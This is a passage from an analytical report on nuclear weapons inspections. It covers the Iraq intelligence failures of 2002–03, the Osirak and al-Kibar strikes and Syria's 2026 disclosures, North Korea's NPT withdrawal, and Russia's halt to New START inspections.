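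The tubes were also poorly suited to enriching uranium. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many. The CIA's side had considered the price of up to $17.50 a tube suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27.

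The rocket explanation left some questions about why Iraq had specified such precise tubes. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had used less precise tubes for these rockets in the past and was accepting lower-quality, locally made ones just before the war. It attributed the strict specifications mainly to engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets. It found no design for a centrifuge that would have used the tubes.

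### What the inspectors did when they returned

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003. The IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March, when its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Security Council.

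The IAEA investigated the tubes and concluded, like the Energy Department, that they were probably for rockets. ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a renewed nuclear programme.

The inspectors also exposed a forgery that the American agencies had missed. The October estimate had repeated a foreign intelligence report that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The United States obtained documents about the supposed deal in early October 2002, but according to the commission, its agencies waited more than six months to check properly whether they were genuine. The IAEA received copies in February 2003 and told the Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. The IAEA could have established this in Vienna, since it only had to examine the documents, but it needed access to Iraq and its officials to check for any other evidence of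 a purchase.

UNMOVIC's results were less conclusive. Its inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had resumed chemical or biological weapons programmes, and they supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But Iraq still could not prove what had happened to all its old chemical and biological weapons. Less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of UNMOVIC, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

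One reason the inspections did not stop the war is that they could disprove particular claims much faster than they could show that Iraq had no weapons anywhere. Another is that the intelligence agencies did not revise their views. In December 2002, the CIA reported that the agencies had "low confidence" in their ability to monitor Iraq's chemical programme, but in January they still repeated the estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes. The CIA told senior officials that the rocket explanation for the tubes was probably a cover story. Its doubts about Curveball never reached Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, before he presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council on 5 February.

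In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, a former IAEA inspector blames governments for disregarding what the inspectors knew. He writes that by 1998 there was "general agreement" that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. This overstates the agreement, since American agencies still thought in 1998 that Iraq had kept parts of its chemical programme, and UNSCOM could not verify the biological declaration. His claim is better supported for the nuclear programme, where the IAEA had no evidence of weapons before it left and found no renewed programme when it returned.

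### How much the missing inspectors explain

American intelligence agencies had earlier been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons when they lacked access. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 war they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, whereas Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. The agencies learned little more about the biological programme for four years. In 1995, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could use. This pressure, along with Husayn Kamil's defection, led to the admission.

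The agencies underestimated Iraq in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. Analysts remembered how well Iraq had hidden its work, and their fear of missing something again contributed to the overestimate. Inspectors had also missed the secret programme before 1991, but they did much better afterwards, when they had wider powers and governments told them where to look. Intelligence was most useful in Iraq when inspectors could follow it up.

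Inspectors in Iraq between 1998 and 2002 would probably have prevented the worst errors about chemical and biological weapons. They could have visited the depots with the trucks and searched for the mobile plants, and American analysts would have had newer evidence than the accounts from the 1990s. Inspectors might have made less difference to the nuclear judgement. The CIA's side had neglected information that inspectors collected in 1996 and kept its view when inspectors disagreed in 2003. I think the habit of treating contrary evidence as deception contributed more to this error than the absence of inspectors did.

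The effect of the intelligence on policy is harder to assess. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Kerr and colleagues thought that policymakers had deferred to the agencies on weapons, where the agencies' secret information seemed to give them special expertise. Policymakers paid little attention, however, to the agencies' largely accurate warnings about Iraq after Saddam. A Carnegie Endowment study, quoted by the research group BASIC, accused officials of having "systematically misrepresented the threat". If the government had already decided on war, better intelligence might have made the war harder to justify but not prevented it.

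Surveillance is easier in Iran than it was in Iraq in one respect. Iraq had no stockpile to find, but inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium shortly before the strikes, and American satellites can watch the places where much of it probably lies. The satellites may well detect an attempt to dig it out, but they are much less able to show whether Iran moved some of it earlier or what it is building elsewhere. If the United States bombed any suspicious movement, it would be acting on the kind of evidence that misled it about the trucks in Iraq.

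In November 2002, American analysts admitted that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of Iraq's chemical stockpile, but two months later they still gave a figure for it. In June 2026, the IAEA described its ignorance of Iran's uranium in nearly the same terms, but it gave only the estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current one.

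## States that stayed in the treaty after a strike: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Iraq and Syria both stayed in the NPT after Israel bombed their reactors, and both still managed to hide their most important nuclear activities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq kept admitting IAEA inspectors throughout the 1980s, but outsiders noticed very little of its nuclear weapons programme. After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, Syria let inspectors into the site for one day and then refused further visits.

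### Osirak

Iraq bought the reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for science. Israel was convinced it served a secret weapons programme. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Israel also argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could cause a meltdown.

Before the strike, the IAEA regularly inspected Osirak and French technicians worked there. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), which reprints an opinion article, argues that the inspectors and technicians would probably have noticed if Iraq had diverted much of the highly enriched fuel or tried to make plutonium. This can't be tested, but it is plausible because inspectors could count the fuel and Iraq depended on a foreign supplier.

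Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the 1981 attack led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, which was uranium enrichment according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade after the strike Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

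A 2005 study by Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, casts doubt on how much Iraq lost in the strike. Reiter found that the reactor was poorly designed for making weapons-grade plutonium, according to Hot Air's summary. Braut-Hegghammer's account implies that Israel closed off an easier route to a bomb, but Reiter's evidence suggests that route was never very promising. The disagreement affects whether the strike gained Israel any time. It matters less for inspection, because in both accounts Iraq's weapons effort in the 1980s took place outside the reactor that inspectors had been watching.

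Iraq could hide its enrichment work without shutting inspectors out. They returned to the declared sites and checked the declared material, and their reports on it could be accurate. But Iraq had declared no enrichment programme, so inspectors had no inventory to verify, no design to check against a building and nothing to seal. They also did not yet have the Additional Protocol to help them look beyond the declared sites.

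The inspections had this weakness before the strike. Iraq could have hidden an enrichment plant equally well without the attack, which mainly gave it a reason to do so. Still, routine visits probably made the danger look smaller than it was. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and "create a false sense of security". Continued inspections at the old sites can add to this effect, and an attacked state may find them more useful than expelling the inspectors, which would cause alarm.

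### Al-Kibar: silence and demolition

Syria's reactor was near the Euphrates in the east of the country, at a site usually called al-Kibar and known to the IAEA as Dair Alzour. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) used satellite images to date the start of construction to between late April and early August 2001. Syria had not declared the site, so inspectors had never been there. Israeli aircraft destroyed the main building on 6 September 2007, along with evidence the inspectors had not known existed.

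Neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss the 2007 strike. In late October, JTA (2007), a Jewish news agency, reported that Israel had given no details of the raid and that Syria denied having a reactor project. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). Syria had reason to stay quiet, because complaining that Israel had bombed a nuclear reactor would have meant admitting that it had secretly built one.

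Within days of the raid, Syria demolished what remained of the building, bulldozed the site and put up a new building over the buried rubble, according to the Washington Institute (2008), an American research group. The IAEA could not observe this work as it happened. The first commercial satellite image it could obtain was from 24 October, 48 days after the bombing, and by then much of the clearing was done.

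The agency first received detailed information on 24 April 2008, when the United States told it that the destroyed building had been a reactor. ElBaradei (2008) deplored the delay in *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*. On 2 May, the agency asked Syria to let inspectors visit al-Kibar and three other places that some governments had linked to it.

### One visit

Syria let inspectors visit al-Kibar but not the other three places. On 23 June 2008, more than nine months after the bombing, the inspectors entered every building on the site and took samples. Syria called this access a "transparency measure", which implied that it had no duty to grant it. It said the site was military but provided no documents to support that.

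They also said the building could not have been a reactor because the local electricity supply was unreliable and Syria lacked trained staff and large quantities of treated water. Inspectors were able to check part of this and found enough pumping capacity to cool a 25-megawatt (thermal) reactor, the size the Americans had described, and enough electricity to run the pumps. Old photographs and satellite images also showed a structure about the right size and shape to shield a reactor. The agency acknowledged that none of this ruled out another use.

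Syria had more difficulty explaining the samples, in which laboratories found a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. In a letter of 11 November, Syria replied that the particles could only have come from the Israeli missiles. It objected that there were very few of them, and that one sample contained three while four others taken within 30 metres contained none.

The uneven spread of the particles is weak evidence of their origin, since an explosion followed by bulldozing could scatter material in almost any pattern. The type of uranium is more informative. Munitions makers who use uranium normally choose *depleted* uranium, a by-product of enrichment that contains less uranium-235 than the natural metal. The particles were natural uranium, so they fit Syria's account poorly. They did not fully fit the American account either, because the United States had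 said that nobody had yet put nuclear material into the reactor. Workers or equipment could have carried traces from a place where Syria was making fuel, but in 2008 the agency knew of no such place.

Visiting the three other sites might have settled the question. Satellite images showed that somebody landscaped the ground and removed large containers shortly after the agency asked to visit. The agency said this work might be unrelated, but asked for an explanation and a visit. Syria first said that a second visit had to wait for "necessary arrangements", then that it would depend on the sample results. When the agency sent the results, Syria disputed them. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, recorded that Syria had not answered any of the agency's letters since August 2009.

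### The finding of 2011

On 24 May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria promised two days later to cooperate. On 9 June, without waiting to see whether it would, the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2011).

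Syria's breach was building the reactor in secret, so it counted even though the reactor was unfinished and had no fuel. The board made no finding that Syria had diverted nuclear material. Such a finding would have required some knowledge of what material Syria had.

Syria's obstruction therefore did not prevent an adverse finding. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, said the agency had "obtained enough information to draw a conclusion", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. But the obstruction kept the rest of the programme hidden. After three years of inquiry, the agency could say what had probably stood at one site, but it did not know where the reactor's fuel was or who had made it.

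### What the delay in sharing intelligence cost

ElBaradei reported in 2008 that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" the agency. The bombing destroyed the building and gave Syria a reason to clear the ground. Because the information came late, nobody had asked to inspect the building while it was standing.

Syria would have found an intact reactor very hard to explain away. Inspectors admitted in the summer of 2007 could have looked inside the building and asked for its drawings. If Syria had refused to admit them, the building would still have been visible from above, and the agency could have demanded a special inspection. ElBaradei told CNN that countries with suspicions should bring them to the agency, and that "to bomb first and then ask questions later" undermined the system.

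Israel understandably kept quiet, because a request for inspection would have warned Syria, which might then have strengthened its air defences or argued with the agency for months while finishing and fuelling the reactor. Syria's behaviour after the June 2008 visit suggests that the agency would have struggled to get a quick answer. Withholding the information allowed Israel to strike by surprise, but it also deprived the inspectors of their best chance to establish the facts.

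The delay after the bombing probably mattered less at al-Kibar itself, because Syria demolished the ruins so quickly that inspectors could hardly have arrived first even if Washington had called the next morning. It may have mattered more at the three related sites, where Syria had almost eight months to prepare before anyone asked to visit. The delay also made it harder for the agency to argue its case. For the first weeks after the bombing, the agency had to rely on satellite images from governments, and in November 2008 it was still arranging to show Syria the images that their owners had only recently agreed to release. Until then, Syria was answering an accusation without having seen all the evidence behind it.

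### Access after 2024

The first new access came in 2024, shortly before President Bashar al-Assad lost power, when his government let the agency take samples at three places related to the reactor, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, says inspectors took the samples at al-Kibar, but Grossi told the board in September 2025 that they came from the related sites.

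Laboratories found many particles of processed natural uranium in samples from one of the three sites. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. These were probably the sites that Syria had closed to inspectors in 2008. If so, the traces had survived both the landscaping and the 16 years since. The particles showed what kind of work somebody had done there, but not how much uranium Syria had processed or where it had gone.

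Assad fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access. According to *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, the new authorities could not explain the particles. For another year, the agency did not have the fuel.

On 17 July 2026, Syria told the agency about a site it had never declared and invited inspectors to examine it. Grossi went there in August with a team that had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material, according to his account in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste. The inspectors installed cameras, and Syria has since supplied accounting reports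 for the material.

Israel and the United States apparently knew about the hiding place long before the agency did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israel had been monitoring a nuclear store called "Site 99" for about two years and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. American and Israeli officials then discussed the site for more than a year. When the United States raised it with the Syrians, they said they had not known it held nuclear material. The United States brought in the IAEA only after Israel detected movements nearby and suspected that the Syrians were trying to reach the store.

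The agency has not said whether Site 99 is the place it visited, as Ynet pointed out, but the dates fit. If it is, foreign intelligence was right about the location but less accurate about the contents. An American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from al-Kibar. Inspectors found tens of tonnes of finished fuel. Although a willing government had given them unrestricted access for 13 months, they still needed someone to tell them which wall to break through to find it.

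### What the inspectors recovered

Syrian and IAEA experts also began digging at al-Kibar and removed remains of the reactor from under reinforced concrete, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). By 29 August they had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The agency confirmed its earlier view that the design was gas-cooled and used graphite to slow the neutrons. Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and that its type was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

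The agency could now also say what three related sites were for, whereas in 2008 it could say only that they "may be of relevance". One was for converting uranium or making fuel. The other two were temporary stores for building material, and Syria had also planned to use one of them for reprocessing, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Reprocessing could have extracted the plutonium that a reactor of this kind makes in its fuel.

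On 1 September 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had resolved its outstanding questions about Syria (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Eight days later the board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had submitted the resolution (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The same day, the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

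Syria's membership of the treaty helped because its safeguards agreement had stayed in force, so the new government could correct the breach by filing the reports and designs that the old one had withheld. But membership had not led Assad to file them in the 13 years after the board's finding. The breakthrough came from a new government that could blame the programme on its predecessor and wanted better relations abroad, and inspectors cannot count on a similar change of government elsewhere.

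### What late access could not recover

Syria had 73 tonnes in August 2026, but that measurement does not prove it never had more. The size of the find is somewhat reassuring, since a North Korean reactor of similar type and power takes roughly 50 tonnes of fuel, so the rods would be about enough to fill the Syrian one. But the agency has no verified starting inventory from the 2000s and no seals or camera recordings from the years in between. It has to reconstruct the history from the material itself and from whatever the Syrians can find or remember.

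Some checks were also unfinished when the board closed the file. Inspectors had visited two more locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, but on 1 September they were still waiting for their sample results. The excavation at al-Kibar was also continuing. The board's decision settled Syria's legal position, but the agency could still learn more about the programme.

The published findings also do not explain what was in the containers that left the related sites in 2008. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past*, an opinion article, lists other open questions, including whether North Korea helped Syria prepare to separate plutonium and whether anyone planned to help it enrich uranium or design a weapon. Buildings and fuel are poor evidence of plans that nobody carried out. Grossi said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", even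 though his inspectors now had its reactor fuel under camera surveillance.

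## North Korea's withdrawal under threat

North Korea expelled inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the NPT under diplomatic and economic pressure. It said it feared an American attack, but nobody had bombed its nuclear sites. It is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. The case is good evidence about how a threatened state may curtail inspections and transparency, but only indirect evidence about a state whose sites an enemy has already hit.

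### The first crisis

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The state news agency, KCNA (2003), blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea. According to a chronology posted by ECWA USA, North Korea declared seven sites and about 90 grams of plutonium in May 1992, and said it had extracted the plutonium from 89 defective fuel rods. That amount is about 1% of a significant quantity.

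IAEA inspectors compared the plutonium North Korea had declared with the waste left from extracting it. The two did not match, and the agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 it also refused a formal demand for a special inspection.

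KCNA said that the sites were military bases, that the agency was acting on American intelligence, and that letting inspectors in would "make the act of reconnaissance legitimate" for a country with which North Korea was still at war. This fear may have been real, and Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear in explaining why rivals reject inspections. But the agency's own measurements had raised the question about the plutonium, and the two sites were probably the best places to answer it.

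On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its two stated reasons were a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). On 1 April, the IAEA board found North Korea in non-compliance. According to a UN account, the Security Council then voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet its obligations. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend the withdrawal.

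North Korea now claimed a "unique status", under which it owed the agency only enough access to preserve continuity of knowledge. Inspectors could change the tapes and batteries in their cameras, but they could not check whether the 1992 declaration was complete. In December 1993, the agency's head, Hans Blix, told the board that such limited checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared plants were being used peacefully.

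The greatest loss of evidence came in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. It claimed that this was the reactor's first core. If it had replaced some fuel earlier, it could have extracted plutonium from that batch too. Measuring the rods could have helped inspectors determine whether any fuel had been replaced, but North Korea removed them so hastily, and in such a way, that the inspectors could not make the measurements. North Korea was still admitting inspectors at the time, which shows that a state can destroy evidence without ending inspections.

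On 10 June the board condemned the unloading, and three days later North Korea gave up its membership of the IAEA. The agency considered the safeguards agreement unaffected. Former US President Jimmy Carter's visit that month eased the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, an international consortium would supply two light-water reactors by 2003, according to NTI, and the United States would provide 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

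Inspectors monitored five frozen facilities at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002. But North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The agency estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, and North Korea would not even discuss a programme for doing so. The freeze stopped plutonium production at the known plants, but it left the old discrepancy unexplained and did not let inspectors see what was happening in the rest of the country.

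### The second crisis

On 16 October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, replied that the United States had made the accusation without evidence. North Korea now publishes photographs of its centrifuges, but they do not show how advanced the programme was in 2002.

The consortium halted the oil deliveries from December. North Korea already had a reasonable complaint about the reactors. The first reactor was supposed to be finished in 2003, but workers had poured the first concrete only in August 2002, although the IAEA notes that the project had kept to its revised schedule since early 2000.

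On 12 December, North Korea told the agency that it was ending the freeze because of the oil. The agency asked it to leave the seals and cameras alone until experts could meet. Between 22 and 24 December, North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment at the reactor, the spent fuel pond and the reprocessing plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. The pond was the most urgent concern because it held the fuel unloaded in 1994, and North Korea could extract plutonium from that fuel without first running the reactor. On 27 December, North Korea ordered the inspectors out, and they left four days later.

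North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. In KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government said that the United States had put it in an "axis of evil", singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack and cut off its oil. It also called the IAEA a servant of Washington, citing two recent board resolutions. The government denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and offered to prove this to the United States through separate verification if the American threats stopped.

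The withdrawal was also a bid for concessions. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) noted that North Korea said it might reverse the decision if the oil supplies resumed. North Korea's public statements cannot show whether it mainly feared an attack, hoped for a better bargain or wanted a pretext to build a bomb.

### Whether North Korea left the treaty

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea gave one day's. It argued that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993, before it suspended its first notice, so the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January 2003. But Article X has no procedure for pausing a notice and resuming it ten years later. North Korea also could not have cited the oil cut-off or the "axis of evil" as reasons in its March 1993 notice, because both came later.

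Kirgis (2003) argues in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that missing the notice deadline does not necessarily make a withdrawal invalid. The treaty words the notice as a promise, not as a condition of withdrawal. A state that could show harm from the haste might therefore be entitled to reparation, but the withdrawal would stand. The withdrawal also arguably took effect three months late. The NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, considers it clear that North Korea's obligations had ended by then at the latest.

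North Korea's reasons for withdrawing are harder to challenge, because Article X lets each state judge its own. Kirgis thought customary law might require good faith, but noted that the treaty provides no way to test it. Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* suggests that the Security Council may test it, since a withdrawing state must send the Council its reasons.

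An IAEA spokesman said the agency considered North Korea's safeguards agreement to be in force until the three-month notice period ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. On that view, the agency's board could still hold North Korea to the agreement on 12 February 2003, when it found the country in further non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The Council took up the matter on 9 April, a day before the period ended, and only expressed "concern".

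Members of the treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea left it. At their conferences, officials kept its nameplate behind the chair's desk to avoid implying either that it was still a member or that it had left. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, called this a "dispiriting diplomatic charade". Hiroshima for Peace's *Acceptance and Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations* points out that North Korea broke the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons if its withdrawal was invalid or if it acquired them before it left. The question has mattered less in practice since 2006, because the Security Council has separately ordered North Korea to abandon its weapons and follow the terms of its safeguards agreement.

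### The first test and the partial return

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Ford writes that China had kept the Council from acting on the withdrawal until the test.

Inspectors returned in July 2007, after four and a half years away, under an agreement between North Korea and five other countries, including the United States and China. They confirmed that North Korea had shut down five facilities, which they then sealed. The agreement's inspection arrangement covered the shutdown but not the material North Korea had produced in their absence. In September 2008, North Korea had them remove their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. It ended all cooperation in April 2009, and the last inspectors left on the 16th. Unlike the access of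 inspectors in Syria, theirs had depended on a political agreement, and it ended when that agreement collapsed. North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon in May 2009 and held more tests in 2013, 2016 and 2017.

### What closing bought and cost

By shutting out inspectors, North Korea gained the use of the plutonium in the 1994 fuel and several years to work with it unobserved. It gave up the prospect of two modern reactors and, after the test, came under heavy sanctions. Its immediate losses were smaller than they appear, however, because oil deliveries had already stopped and the reactors were years late, which left its partners little to withhold.

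North Korea was already close to producing bomb material when it expelled inspectors in 2002. It probably had undeclared plutonium by 1992, and in 2002 it had a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a pond full of used fuel. Expelling the inspectors did not create the weapons programme, but it removed a restraint on it. A state that ended inspections without such assets would stay in danger for longer.

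In April 2026, Grossi put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", according to Euronews (2026). In November, the country's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called nuclear weapons the strongest guarantee of its sovereignty, according to Al Momento's *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear* (2026). President Trump has given other governments some reason to agree with her. In August, he said his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, was "a good thing" because Kim had 57 warheads, and that the United States could not allow Iran to have any, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). But having nuclear weapons now cannot explain why nobody attacked North Korea while it was still building them.

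### Why nobody attacked

North Korea could have done terrible damage without a nuclear weapon. Seoul, South Korea's capital, is within range of artillery across the border, and US troops were in the country. North Korea threatened war even over measures short of a strike. On the day of the withdrawal, its UN ambassador said that any UN sanctions would be "a declaration of war", according to *UN/KOREA (L-Only)* (Donahower, 2003). RFE/RL (2003) reported similar threats before North Korea announced the withdrawal.

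Uncertainty about North Korea's plutonium may have added to this protection. The 1992 discrepancy was still unresolved, so an attacker could not rule out that the country already had enough for a bomb. But the artillery was known to exist, and it would have been a strong deterrent even if inspectors had accounted for all the plutonium.

The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which it did ten weeks after the withdrawal, and a second war would have competed for the same forces and attention. Washington reacted calmly at first, calling the withdrawal a concern but "not unexpected", according to Dawn's *N. Korea withdraws from NPT* (2003). Iraq was invaded after readmitting inspectors and North Korea was not invaded after expelling them, but this is little evidence about the effect of inspections because the two countries differed in so many other ways, above all in the harm they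 could do to a neighbour.

China had its own reasons to prevent a war. It borders North Korea and has had a mutual defence treaty with it since 1961. A North Korean collapse could have sent refugees into China and brought American troops closer to its border. China delayed sanctions by obstructing them in the Security Council, but this alone would not have stopped a strike, since the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation. The risk of a wider war with China was a more serious obstacle. All these conditions held in early 2003, so the case cannot show which was decisive.

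The conditions that protected North Korea carry over poorly to most other states. Iran can fire missiles at Israel and at American bases and disrupt shipping in the Gulf, but this did not prevent the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. Russia and China have voted with Iran at the IAEA, but neither had promised to fight for it. Iran also no longer has working plants, as North Korea did when it shut out inspectors. If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty now, it would have to rebuild while being watched by two enemies that have already bombed it. A major nuclear power is much better protected than North Korea was in 2003, but its arsenal protects it whether or not it admits inspectors.

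### What the agency can see from outside

Since April 2009, the IAEA has had to follow North Korea's programme through satellite images and published material, which can reveal a good deal about large plants. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes how melting river ice and steam in December 2023 showed that a new light-water reactor was discharging warm water, which meant it had started up. The agency tracks the older reactor the same way, and that reactor's pauses in 2023–24 matched its past operating cycles. In March 2026, Grossi said that North Korea appeared to have reprocessed another batch of the older reactor's fuel between January and September 2025, according to VOA's *IAEA "북한 영변 핵시설 가동 지속…강선 농축시설도 운영 중"* (2026).

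Enrichment is harder to follow because centrifuges sit inside ordinary-looking buildings. North Korea began constructing such a building at Yongbyon in December 2024, and by March 2026 Grossi could say only that its size, power supply and cooling resembled those of the enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital. In June, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. The agency matched the photographs with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The plant could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).

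The photographs confirmed what the agency had inferred from outside, but they were also propaganda, and North Korea chose what they showed. A nuclear-armed state that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to display its centrifuges, while one still building a weapon would probably hide them. Programmes that other states close to inspectors may therefore be harder to follow than North Korea's is today.

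On 18 November 2026, Grossi reported that North Korea had begun extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The agency can date construction to within weeks, but without access it cannot confirm whether a plant is operating, how its equipment is arranged or what it is for. The light-water reactor may have produced several kilograms of plutonium in its fuel, but the amount "cannot be determined" without knowing more about the reactor's power, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). The EU (2026) told the agency's board in September that the agency also lacks the information to judge whether that reactor is safe.

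## Russia's suspension of New START inspections

Russia had accepted American inspections under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces. It began refusing them in August 2022. Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need secrecy to protect an unfinished weapon. When it suspended the treaty in February 2023, it cited Ukrainian drone strikes on its bomber bases and said the West had helped with them, but those strikes took place four months after it began refusing inspections.

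### What New START provided

The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Twice a year, each country declared which treaty-limited weapons it had and where they were. Between declarations, it notified the other when a missile or launcher changed location or status. Each side could also conduct up to 18 on-site inspections a year. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

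Inspections were most useful for counting warheads. At a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) adds that the risk of detection helped deter false declarations.

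The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. They could exchange telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests, for up to five launches a year. A joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year to deal with complaints.

### How Russia closed its bases

In March 2020, Russia and the United States agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed restarting them but could not agree on how, the Arms Control Association reported. Other parts of the treaty continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two countries published new figures for their forces on 1 March and kept notifying each other of launcher movements, according to NTI.

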